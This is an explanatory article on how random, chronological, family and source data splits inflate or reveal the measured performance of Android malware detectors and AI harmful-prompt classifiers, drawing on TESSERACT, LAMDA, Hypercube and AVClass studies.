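# Time, family and source splits in testing security classifiers and AI content classifiers

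## How can the way data is split make a classifier look better than it is?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. Developers of machine-learning classifiers collect labelled examples and use a training procedure to fit a sorting rule to some of them. They then test the classifier on the examples they kept out of training and report the score. Which examples they keep out can change that score a great deal, even when the classifier and the data stay the same.

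Malware detectors are classifiers that separate malicious software from benign software. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020), antivirus products rely mostly on signatures, which are patterns specific to the malware they detect and take analysts a lot of work to develop. Machine learning is attractive because a fitted rule might also work on programs nobody has seen before. Content classifiers label text and other content, such as a post, a prompt or a language model's answer, as harmful, abusive, an attempt at misuse, or acceptable. Online platforms use them against hate speech. AI developers use them to screen for harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model will read).

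Two properties of malware and harmful prompts make classifiers for them hard to test. First, people change them on purpose to get past detectors, which is why, according to Raff and Nicholas, malicious programs change faster than benign ones. Second, they arrive in batches of near-copies. A malware family is a group of samples derived from common code. Conficker, for example, was prevalent in 2008 and 2009 and went through five major revisions. A single variant of a family can circulate as many files that differ in their bytes but do substantially the same thing. The nearest equivalent for prompts is a template, a wording or technique that people reuse with different requests. "Family" below covers both.

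### Training sets, test sets and k-fold cross-validation

Developers train a classifier on one part of the data, the training set, and hold back another part, the test set, to score it. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that without this separation, a model that just repeated the labels of items it had already seen would get a perfect score but could still fail on everything else.

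Holding data back for testing is wasteful when data is scarce, so researchers often use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k parts, or folds, train on all but one, and test on the one left out. They do this k times, so that each fold is the test set once, and report the average score. With k = 5, five classifiers each train on four-fifths of the data.

A test result forecasts future performance only if the training items, test items and future items are all independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Statisticians call such data "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. The scikit-learn guide says that this assumption is common in theory but "rarely holds in practice", and Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspects that it is wrong more often than right. Shuffling the data before splitting it does no harm if the assumption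 holds, but otherwise it makes the test set resemble the training set more closely than future data will. In the guide's example, if news articles in order of publication are shuffled, each test article has training articles from around the same date, so the score comes out too high.

### What the scores measure

Most of the usual measures are calculated from counts of right and wrong decisions. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with a test set of 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive (here, harmful). The classifier flags 170 items, of which 80 are harmful and 90 are harmless, so it misses 20 harmful items.

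- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Security papers also call it the detection rate or true positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80 of 170, or 0.471.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 0.10.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.593. It is high only when both are high.

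Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, which is 0.89 in this example. It can be very misleading when harmful items are rare. If 1% of items are harmful, a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.99.

Many classifiers give each item a numerical score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one against the other. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC summarises every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Users of antivirus software abandon a product that keeps blocking their legitimate programs, and Raff and Nicholas report that most malware studies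 that stress the need for few false positives reach false positive rates between 1% and 0.1%. Recall at a fixed low false positive rate is therefore usually more useful than AUC for malware detection.

### Four ways to divide the same data

A **random split** divides the data into training and test sets by chance, ignoring date, family and source. Shuffled k-fold cross-validation does this k times. Random splitting is also the easy option, because scikit-learn's convenience function for splitting data can't take account of groups. Even if the data is kept in date order, k-fold with five consecutive folds trains on items newer than the test items in four of the five rounds.

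In a **chronological split**, every training item is older than every test item. scikit-learn's version for time series trains on the first block of data and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on.

A **family split** puts all of a family's samples in either the training set or the test set. The general tool for this is group k-fold, which the scikit-learn guide illustrates with medical data by putting all of a patient's samples in the same fold. The groups can be hard to identify. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, point out that researchers often don't know how their items depend on one another. Prompts, for example, don't come labeled with the template used to write them.

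A **source split** keeps whole datasets, platforms or authors out of training and uses them only for testing. It works the same way as a family split but holds out much larger groups. It also changes more things at once, because two datasets can differ in topic, style, period and what their labellers counted as harmful.

Kapoor and Narayanan class several data-splitting errors as leakage, which they define as a spurious link between inputs and labels that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Their list includes duplicates that land on both sides of the split, training data newer than the test data, and training and test items that depend on each other. They found leakage or related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. They say that whether a dependence between training and test items counts as an error depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In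 one case they cite, a study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its test set contained other images of patients in the training set. The split would have been fine if the claim had been about those same patients.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company has collected 1,000 harmful prompts, 50 from each of 20 templates. Fifteen of the templates have been in use from the start, and the other five first appear in the last three months. The prompts from those three months include all 250 from the new templates and 150 from the old ones. The company's detector catches 98% of prompts from templates it was trained on and 60% of prompts from other templates.

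The company can divide the data in three ways, each time with 600 prompts for training and 400 for testing.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 30 prompts from each of the 20 templates | about 20 prompts from each of the 20 templates | 392 of 400 (98%) |
| Chronological | 600 older prompts, from 15 templates | 150 prompts from those 15 templates, 250 from the 5 new ones | 297 of 400 (74%) |
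| Family | all the prompts from 12 templates | all the prompts from the other 8 | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The random split puts prompts from every template in the training set, because the chance that all 50 prompts from a given template land in the test set is less than one in a billion billion. The detector is therefore never tested on an unfamiliar template, and the score doesn't reflect the 60% rate. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help, since each of the 50 prompts contains a different request.

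Recall on the chronological split is a weighted average of recall on familiar templates and recall on new ones. Of the 400 test prompts, 150 come from familiar templates, and the detector catches 147 of them (98%). The other 250 come from new templates, and it catches 150 (60%). More generally, if s is the share of test prompts from familiar templates, recall is 0.98s + 0.60(1 − s).

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 98% is how well the detector would do on more prompts from the same 20 templates, in the same proportions. It would be a mistake to publish it as a measure of performance on later prompts or new templates. The 74% is how well a detector trained three months ago would have done since then, which is normally what someone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know. The 60% is how well the detector does on a template it has never trained on. It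 is a poor forecast of an ordinary month, when plenty of attackers reuse old material, but a good guide to the day a new technique starts to spread. The example has no figure for a source split, which would need a second collection of prompts from somewhere else.

Real detectors won't have two clean rates like this, because some new templates will resemble old ones and some won't, but the same pattern appears in measured data. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports models that predict how long a line of program code will survive before a programmer removes it. It scores them by concordance, which, like AUC, measures how well a model puts pairs of items in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when each file went entirely to training or test, about 0.75 when each commit did (a commit is a batch of changes that a programmer submits together), and 0.72 when the models were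 trained on the past and tested on the future. Lines from one commit tend to survive for similar lengths of time, and one commit often touches several files, so splitting by file put lines from the same commit in both training and test. Although the researchers had grouped their data, they had used the wrong unit, and the score was still 0.11 higher than in the split by time. Grouping by commit removed most of that excess, even without taking dates into account. A split by repository (a whole software project) gave the lowest scores, which the paper rightly treats separately because they measure how well a model transfers to projects it has never seen.

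### Inflation and decay

Inflation is the amount by which a random-split score exceeds the score from a split that resembles deployment. In the invented example, it is 98 minus 74, or 24 percentage points. This measurement error is already present when the company publishes the score, and a better split removes it without any change to the detector.

Decay is the fall in a fixed classifier's performance as the material it receives gets newer. Its usual cause is concept drift: change over time in the data, or in what counts as the right label. Decay is a real loss, and better testing can only reveal it. Suppose that the 400 recent prompts in the example arrived like this (again invented):

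| Month | From old templates | From new templates | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 128 of 150 (85%) |
| Second | 50 | 100 | 109 of 150 (73%) |
| Third | 0 | 100 | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The detector's score falls from 85% to 60% in two months, and the more realistic overall score of 74% is an average over that period. Retraining each month might prevent much of the decline, but the original 98% would still overstate how well the detector performs on new material.

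Hand shows that a classifier's performance can decay even when the data is split properly. A major UK bank had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997, and the task was to predict which of them would turn out to be bad customers. Hand built a rule on data from just before that period, and its error rate rose over the following years. The rule's coefficients were fixed, so the customers must have changed. A second test on the bank's data compared a simple linear rule with a more elaborate decision tree. The tree was better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The bank has to wait two years to learn how a loan turned out, so it could first have used the tree at roughly that point, and the tree's early lead would have been largely useless in practice.

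Inflation and decay are easy to confuse because they often have the same cause. If nothing drifts, a random split and a chronological split should give about the same score. Roth (2026) tested this on general-purpose tabular data in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Forward-in-time testing trains on less data in its early rounds than random cross-validation does, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to time, so Roth added a control with the same training-set sizes but shuffled rows. On 92 tables of currency prices, where there should be no exploitable pattern over time, the remaining gap in AUC was −0.006, effectively zero. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the gap averaged 0.023 and was positive in only 57% of them. In one credit-card fraud dataset, the gap was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on the full 284,000.

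A random split doesn't always inflate a score, and the average effect in Roth's data is small. I wouldn't carry that average over to malware or jailbreaks, because Roth's datasets are ordinary tables, only a few of them involve anyone trying to defeat the classifier, and he leaves open whether the results extend to text. For malware and jailbreaks too, a random split inflates the score only if the test items are closer to the training items than future items will be, which someone has to measure for each kind of data.

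A fall in score is hardest to interpret under a source split. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish leakage from the failure of a result about one population to hold for another. If a developer claims that a prompt classifier works on prompts in general but tests it only on held-out prompts from its own training collection, the gap between that score and the score on an outside collection is inflation. If the claim covered only the original collection, the first score was right and the classifier doesn't transfer to the outside one. The two collections' labellers may also have used different standards for what counts as harmful, in which case some of the classifier's apparent errors reflect that disagreement.

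### The share of harmful items

A test set can also flatter a classifier through its proportions, however carefully its makers split it by date and family. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the share of items that are harmful. Then:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Take a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 100,000 items.

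| Harmful share | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 0.989 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 0.909 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 0.083 | 0.15 |

The classifier is identical in all three rows. When half the items are harmful, nearly every alarm is correct, but when one item in a thousand is harmful, eleven alarms in twelve are false. Precision, F1 and accuracy change with the share of harmful items. Recall and the false positive rate don't, and neither does AUC as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Baygin and colleagues get a similar fall in precision with a weaker classifier, from 0.889 to 0.008 as the positive share drops from 0.5 to 0.001. An unrealistic mix is a separate fault from a bad split, and *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) found both in work on Android malware.

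Researchers in intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in a computer system's logs, ran into this problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each, so two in every 100,000 records are evidence of an attack. If a detector catches every one of these and falsely flags one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expects the person on duty to stop paying attention.

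Inflation is also hard to notice from precision when harmful items are this rare. If the invented prompt detector has a false positive rate of 1% and one prompt in a thousand is harmful, its precision is 0.089 with the random-split recall of 98% and 0.069 with the chronological recall of 74%. Both are low, and the difference would be easy to miss on a dashboard. But of every thousand harmful prompts, the detector misses 20 at 98% recall and 260 at 74%.

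## How much do malware detectors lose when they are trained only on the past?

Most of the evidence comes from Android, because researchers can use AndroZoo, a public collection of millions of dated apps from Google Play and other app stores. Pendlebury and colleagues credit two earlier groups with the first warnings. In 2015, Kevin Allix and colleagues showed that an Android malware detector gets inflated scores if its training data includes apps newer than the test apps. In a separate study, they found that scores fall when the test data contains a larger share of harmless apps, as it would in real use.

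In 2016, Brad Miller and colleagues also required training data to predate test data. They treated the test period as a single block, so their scores couldn't show a decline within it. They also reported two findings that matter for retraining. Antivirus verdicts on a file take about a year to settle, and an average company could label perhaps 80 files a day by hand.

### The TESSERACT experiment

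To measure the size of the error, Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 AndroZoo apps from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They kept malware at about 10% because estimates of its share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, which runs each file through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They excluded apps in between, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo.

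They ran two well-known detectors on this data. DREBIN records features of an app, such as the permissions it requests, and fits a linear rule to them. MaMaDroid models which of an app's functions call which others, and uses a large set of decision trees to classify the app. In the chronological test, both detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016 without being updated. The table gives their F1 scores, with the same share of malware in the training and test sets.

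| Test | DREBIN, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

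When 10% of the apps are malware, training on earlier apps and testing on later ones lowers DREBIN's score by 0.33 and MaMaDroid's by 0.51 compared with ten-fold cross-validation. Part of the drop may be due to a smaller training set. Cross-validation trains on nine-tenths of the apps, while the date-ordered split trains only on those from 2014, which are less than half of the total. The experiment has no control for training-set size like the one Roth used on tabular data.

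In the backward test, a detector trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones does considerably better than one trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones, so the gap in time is not the only thing that matters. The difference is probably because old families go on producing variants. Later training data therefore contains relatives of earlier malware, while data from 2014 contains nothing from a family that first appears in 2016.

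The columns for 90% malware show almost no loss because even a rule that flags every app scores well there. When 90% of the test apps are malware, that rule has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.90, so its F1 is 0.947. DREBIN's 0.94 is no better, and MaMaDroid's 0.96 is barely better. With 10% malware, the same rule would get 0.18. The training mix also matters, because a detector trained mostly on malware tends to flag more apps. When DREBIN was trained on 10% malware and tested on 90%, its chronological F1 was only 0.62.

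MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 from cross-validation on data that was 86% malware. A similar test on the AndroZoo apps gives 0.97. Using a realistic share of malware lowers that to 0.83, and putting the data in date order lowers it to 0.32. Both the unrealistic share of malware and ignoring date order inflated the published figure, but ignoring date order inflated it much more.

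### Three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these results into three rules for testing:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use.

Allix's and Miller's groups had already stated the rule about training before testing. The rule about matching dates addresses a subtler problem, which arises when researchers get their malware and their harmless apps from different collections. Suppose the malware dates from 2012 and the harmless apps from 2016. Each new version of Android adds functions that apps can call, and malware from 2012 can't call functions that didn't exist yet. A model can therefore separate the two groups by age, treating any recent function as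 a sign of a harmless app, and it would let through malware written in 2016.

In the table, mismatched dates raise the score from 0.58 to 0.77 for DREBIN and from 0.32 to 0.65 for MaMaDroid. But in an extended version of the study, revised in 2025, Pendlebury and colleagues used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, and the mismatch lowered DREBIN's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30. Presumably a cue about dates helps only when it indicates the same class in the training and test sets. Mismatched dates therefore make a score unreliable in a way that subtracting a fixed amount can't correct.

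The rule about the share of malware applies only to the test set. Developers may train on whatever mix works best, as long as they choose it without using the test data.

### Area Under Time

An overall F1 for two years conceals when the errors happened. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score each month separately and combine the results into a measure they call Area Under Time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then:

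AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, from k = 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

AUT is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. For example, if a detector's F1 over four months is 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. These add up to 2.10, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70.

A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, and so would one that rose from 0.50 to 0.90. AUT measures the average score over a period, so measuring decay also requires the monthly scores. AUT also gives every month about the same weight, however few apps the month contains.

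Testing in date order still changed the ranking of detectors. The comparison included a third detector, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features (named DeepDrebin in the extended version). MaMaDroid had the highest F1 reported in the three original papers. In ten-fold cross-validation with 10% malware, DREBIN and the neural network were roughly level, and MaMaDroid was behind. In date order, the neural network came first with an AUT of 0.64 over 24 months, against 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN was ahead for the first few months, so someone who planned to replace their detector soon might still have preferred DREBIN.

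The neural network's lead didn't last either. When Pendlebury and colleagues extended the test period to four years, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. The yearly figures, again for detectors that trained on 2014 and got no updates, show where the scores fell:

| Period | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cross-validation, all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
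| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the first three months of 2015, the two newly trained detectors scored 0.75 and 0.72, which was 0.10 to 0.12 below their cross-validation scores. The much larger fall after that was decay, which cross-validation can't measure because every round trains on apps from all five years.

Detectors for Windows programs and PDF files declined less. On EMBER, a set of Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, a detector trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21. On a collection of PDFs, a detector trained on four weeks of files had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest that malware changes more slowly in these formats, but the comparison is rough. Ten weeks may be too short for much drift, and EMBER's creators chose harder-to-detect malware for the 2018 data, so some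 of the drop on EMBER comes from that choice.

### What retraining recovers

One objection is that companies update their malware detectors more often than every four years. If a company retrains every month, its detector has last month's apps in its training data, so a test that freezes the detector in 2014 makes it look worse than it would be in use.

In the TESSERACT studies, the researchers tested this by adding some of each month's apps, with correct labels, to the training data at the end of the month and retraining. They chose the apps the detector was least certain about, a method known as active learning. The table gives AUT by the share of apps they labelled. The first two columns of scores come from the original study and the last two from the extended one.

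| Apps labelled each month | DREBIN, 24 months | MaMaDroid, 24 months | DREBIN, 48 months | DeepDrebin, 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| F1 from 10-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The objection is largely right about the size of the problem. Over 24 months, full retraining reduces the gap from 0.33 to 0.09 for DREBIN and from 0.51 to 0.15 for MaMaDroid. In the four-year test, it leaves gaps of 0.06 and 0.02. How much cross-validation inflates a score therefore depends on how the owner will maintain the detector. The larger gaps apply if it is trained once and left alone for two years, and the smaller ones if retraining is complete and prompt.

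Few owners could retrain like that, because it means labelling every app. There were 71,988 over two years in the original study and 201,490 over four years in the extended one. The first few labels help most. Labelling 709 apps, or 1% of the total, raised DREBIN's AUT by 0.13, and would take nine days at 80 files a day. But the researchers used a small sample of AndroZoo, which held more than 8.5 million apps, and 1% of everything that reaches a real app store would be far more. The simulation also supplies every label immediately and without mistakes. Miller's group found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so a company that retrains on last month's verdicts is training on some wrong ones.

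One way to manage without new labels is for the detector to withhold its least certain verdicts and leave those apps for a person to examine. In the original study, this raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.72 but left 10,283 apps to examine. For MaMaDroid, it set aside 3,595 apps, and the AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

The other option is to change the share of malware in the training data. Pendlebury and colleagues used the last four months of the training year to choose the best share, which was 25% for DREBIN and 50% for MaMaDroid. DREBIN's AUT rose only to 0.62, and MaMaDroid's rose to 0.53. MaMaDroid missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, which may not be an improvement for whoever has to handle them.

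### A test that runs to 2025

The TESSERACT data stops in 2018. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because AndroZoo had no valid entries for it. They trained four standard kinds of model on 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each of those years as a baseline, and tested on everything later without retraining. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had the highest baseline score:

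| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

All of the loss comes from missed malware. The false positive rate falls, so a company that judged its detector by customer complaints about blocked apps would have thought the detector was improving.

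These F1 scores aren't comparable with TESSERACT's. About 37% of the LAMDA apps are malware, because Haque and colleagues aimed for an even split between malware and benign apps so that models would see more kinds of malware. They fell short of that split in 2017 and from 2023 onwards, so some of the yearly change in F1 will come from the changing share of malware. The percentage of malware missed doesn't depend on that share, and it shows the same pattern. The baseline is also slightly inflated, since the model tested on apps from December 2013 had been trained on apps from most of 2014.

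The decline was uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. An average yearly rate would describe this badly, and a company that tested its detector in 2021 could have concluded that the decline had ended.

Haque and colleagues ran the same models on an older dataset called APIGraph and trained them on apps from 2012. LightGBM's F1 fell from 86.0% on apps from 2013 to 66.8% on apps from 2014, then stayed near that level, averaging 68.2% for 2015 to 2018. How much a detector appears to decay evidently depends on which apps the researchers collected as well as on how many years have passed.

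### Two datasets that obey the rules and disagree

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) criticizes TESSERACT-style testing by comparing results on two datasets that both follow all three TESSERACT constraints. One is APIGraph, and the other is Transcendent, which matches the dataset in the extended TESSERACT study in size, source and period. The researchers limited both to data from 2014 to 2018, trained five detectors on one year at a time, and tested each on the year after. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent, and DeepDrebin's was 0.90 and 0.70. All five detectors did better on APIGraph, by between 0.16 and 0.20, which is more than the inflation that remained after full retraining in the TESSERACT studies.

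The origin of the apps is probably a large part of the explanation. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps were on Google Play, while about 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository. To see what such a mismatch does, Chow and colleagues collected 60,000 apps, half from Google Play and half from other stores, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps from each. They ignored dates in this experiment. DREBIN's F1 scores were:

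| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.78 |
| Google Play | Other stores | 0.27 |
| Malware from one source, harmless apps from the other | The same arrangement | 0.90 |
| Malware from one source, harmless apps from the other | The two sources swapped | 0.08 |

DREBIN got the highest score in the table, 0.90, by learning which store an app came from, as the 0.08 shows. This is the same fault as mismatched dates, but none of TESSERACT's three rules forbids it. The drop from 0.78 to 0.27 comes from a source split and shows that a detector can fail on apps from another store even when its training data was sound.

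The two datasets also define malware differently. APIGraph includes only malware flagged by at least 15 antivirus engines, while Transcendent requires four. A higher threshold leaves out apps on which the engines disagree, which may well be harder for a classifier too. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two engines, the AUT of HCC, the strongest detector on that dataset, fell from 0.84 to 0.77 overall and from 0.84 to 0.68 for the last 18 months. The same change made no clear difference on Transcendent, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

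The dates are open to doubt. TESSERACT dated each app by a timestamp in its code file. Attackers can alter that timestamp, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues checked 25,000 apps and found that the timestamps agreed with the dates the files first appeared on VirusTotal. But even a correct timestamp only records when an app was built, and old malware often comes back. Industry partners of Chow and colleagues confirmed that they still see it years later. A test that orders apps by creation date places this malware in the earlier months, where the detector can train on it, and leaves it out of the later months, when users would still encounter it. The later months then contain a larger share of unfamiliar malware than a real detector would face, so the test may exaggerate decay.

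Chow and colleagues recommend dating each app by when it went up on the store. VirusTotal's dates are a poor substitute. For apps that reached Google Play between 2021 and 2023, the similarity between the two sets of dates was 0.13 to 0.23, where 1 means identical.

Results also depend on the training year, and TESSERACT used only one, 2014. On Transcendent, DREBIN's AUT for the year after training was 0.71 when it trained on 2014, 0.75 on 2015, 0.63 on 2016 and 0.80 on 2017. Another detector, MalScan, scored at least 0.10 below DREBIN in the first three tests but beat it in the last, 0.83 to 0.80. A researcher who ran only the last test would have picked the weaker detector for the other three training years. Chow and colleagues therefore repeat the test with successive training years and report the mean and standard deviation of the AUT, which are 0.72 and 0.06 for DREBIN on Transcendent.

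They are less sure about the 10% share of malware. That figure came from estimates that are now years old, and they found that malware's share of AndroZoo varies from month to month. They keep the 10% figure because no better estimate is available and a common figure makes datasets comparable.

These weaknesses don't justify using a random split, which has all of them and adds its own. But splitting by date isn't enough on its own to make a score trustworthy, and the exact losses in the TESSERACT tables are specific to one collection of apps.

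### Retraining on apps from 2022 to 2024

Chow and colleagues also released Hypercube, a dataset that follows their own advice. All its apps come from Google Play and are dated by upload. An app is labeled malware if at least two engines flag it, and 10% of the apps are malware. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.43 on apps from 2021 to 2023, and 0.59 on a similar sample in which 42% of the apps were malware.

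In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested detectors with regular retraining, using a version of Hypercube that runs to the end of 2024. They trained ten detectors on 67,953 apps from 2021, then gave them 400 new labels a month for the apps the detectors were least certain about. They scored the detectors over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

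They measure decay as the median monthly change in F1, calculated over every pair of months by dividing the change in F1 by the number of months from one to the other. The detector whose monthly scores were 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 falls by about 14 percentage points a month on this measure, while one that scored 0.70 throughout has zero decay, although both have an AUT of 0.70.

They also ran some of the detectors on three older datasets, again with 400 labels a month:

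| Dataset | Best average F1 | Change in F1 per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 92.9% | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| Transcendent | 89.9% | −0.12 to +0.01 |
| An older AndroZoo sample | 84.5% | rising for almost every method |
| Hypercube | 43.5% | −1.61 to −0.81 |

On the older datasets, retraining mostly prevents decay, as the TESSERACT results would suggest. On Hypercube, every detector got worse despite retraining. DREBIN's score averaged 30.4%, even though the 400 labels covered an average of 11.7% of the month's apps. In the original TESSERACT study, labels for 10% of the apps had kept DREBIN's AUT at 0.80. During the Hypercube test, the number of new apps per month fell from about 5,600 to 1,700, so the scores kept falling even as the labels covered a growing share of the apps.

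It isn't clear why Hypercube is so much harder. Its apps are newer, its threshold for labelling an app as malware is lower, it uses a different kind of date, and it avoids the mismatch between stores that makes APIGraph easy. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. Herzog and colleagues give no random-split score for Hypercube, so the 43.5% isn't evidence of inflation, since a random split might have produced a low score too. The downward trend is better evidence, because it shows detectors decaying despite monthly retraining.

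Retraining with active learning works best if a detector is uncertain about the apps it gets wrong, but in the same results, only 30.6% of the best method's errors were among the 400 apps a month it was most uncertain about. Analysts who checked only those apps would have missed more than two-thirds of its mistakes. If they had picked 400 apps a month at random, they would have found 11.7% of the errors on average.

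## How much do malware detectors lose on families they have never seen?

In a chronological split, the test malware is newer than the training malware, and some of it comes from families that were absent from the training data. Tests like TESSERACT's measure the combined effect of both differences. A family split can measure the effect of new families alone, but only if researchers know which family each file belongs to. They usually get that information from antivirus products, whose family names are unreliable.

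### How a file gets its family name

An analyst can take hours or even days to examine one malicious file by hand, according to *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025). Researchers with millions of files instead use VirusTotal's reports, which cover about 70 antivirus products. Each vendor names malware in its own way. In a made-up example from the paper, six of nine products correctly identify a file's family, but they use four different names for it: Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos. Two more give no family, and the last wrongly names Zbot.

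AVClass, a free tool that Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues (2016) introduced in *AVCLASS*, reduces such a list to one name. In their worked example, ten antivirus engines have flagged the same file:

1. AVClass deletes any label that exactly matches another engine's, because one of the two probably copied it. Nine labels remain.
2. It breaks the labels into words and discards those that don't identify a family, such as "Trojan", "Adware" and "Win32". This leaves three votes for "solimba", two for "firseria", two for "outbrowse" and one for a meaningless number.
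3. It merges aliases. Solimba is another name for firseria, so firseria now has five votes.
4. It drops any name that only one engine uses and picks the most common of the rest. Firseria wins by five votes to two.

AVClass finds aliases by counting how often names occur together. If more than 94% of the files with one name also have another, it treats the two as the same family. If no family name remains after these steps, AVClass calls the file a singleton. In the largest collection that Sebastián and colleagues processed, 19.2% of the 7.25 million files were singletons.

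ClarAVy, a newer tool for the same job, estimates how often each product mistakes one family for another and weights its votes accordingly. It also merges two very differently spelled names only if each nearly always appears with the other, whereas AVClass accepts a one-way relationship.

### Where the names go wrong

Joyce and colleagues tested ClarAVy and AVClass on two collections whose family names don't come from antivirus products. ClarAVy named the right family for 64% of the files in the first collection and 57% in the second, compared with 54% and 44% for AVClass. Better voting can't fix all of these errors, because no antivirus product had given the right name for almost a fifth of the files in the first collection. *MOTIF* (2021), which introduced that collection, reports that a simple majority vote found the right family for 1,178 of its 3,095 files and a wrong one for 719. The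 other 1,198 had no majority.

Naming errors damage a family split when they divide one family among several names. Members of that family can then end up in both the training and test sets, so that some of the supposedly new malware comes from a family the detector has already seen. Merging two families under one name does little harm, and giving all of a family's files the same wrong name does none, because the files still stay together.

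Unfortunately, AVClass more often splits one family across several names than puts different families under one name. Sebastián and colleagues tested it on three collections of Windows malware. Its scores for keeping different families apart were between 89% and 96%, but its scores for keeping each family under one name were 94%, 67% and 46%. The 46% is probably so low largely because AVClass did not recognise "smartfortress" as another name for winwebsec, the family that made up 59% of that collection.

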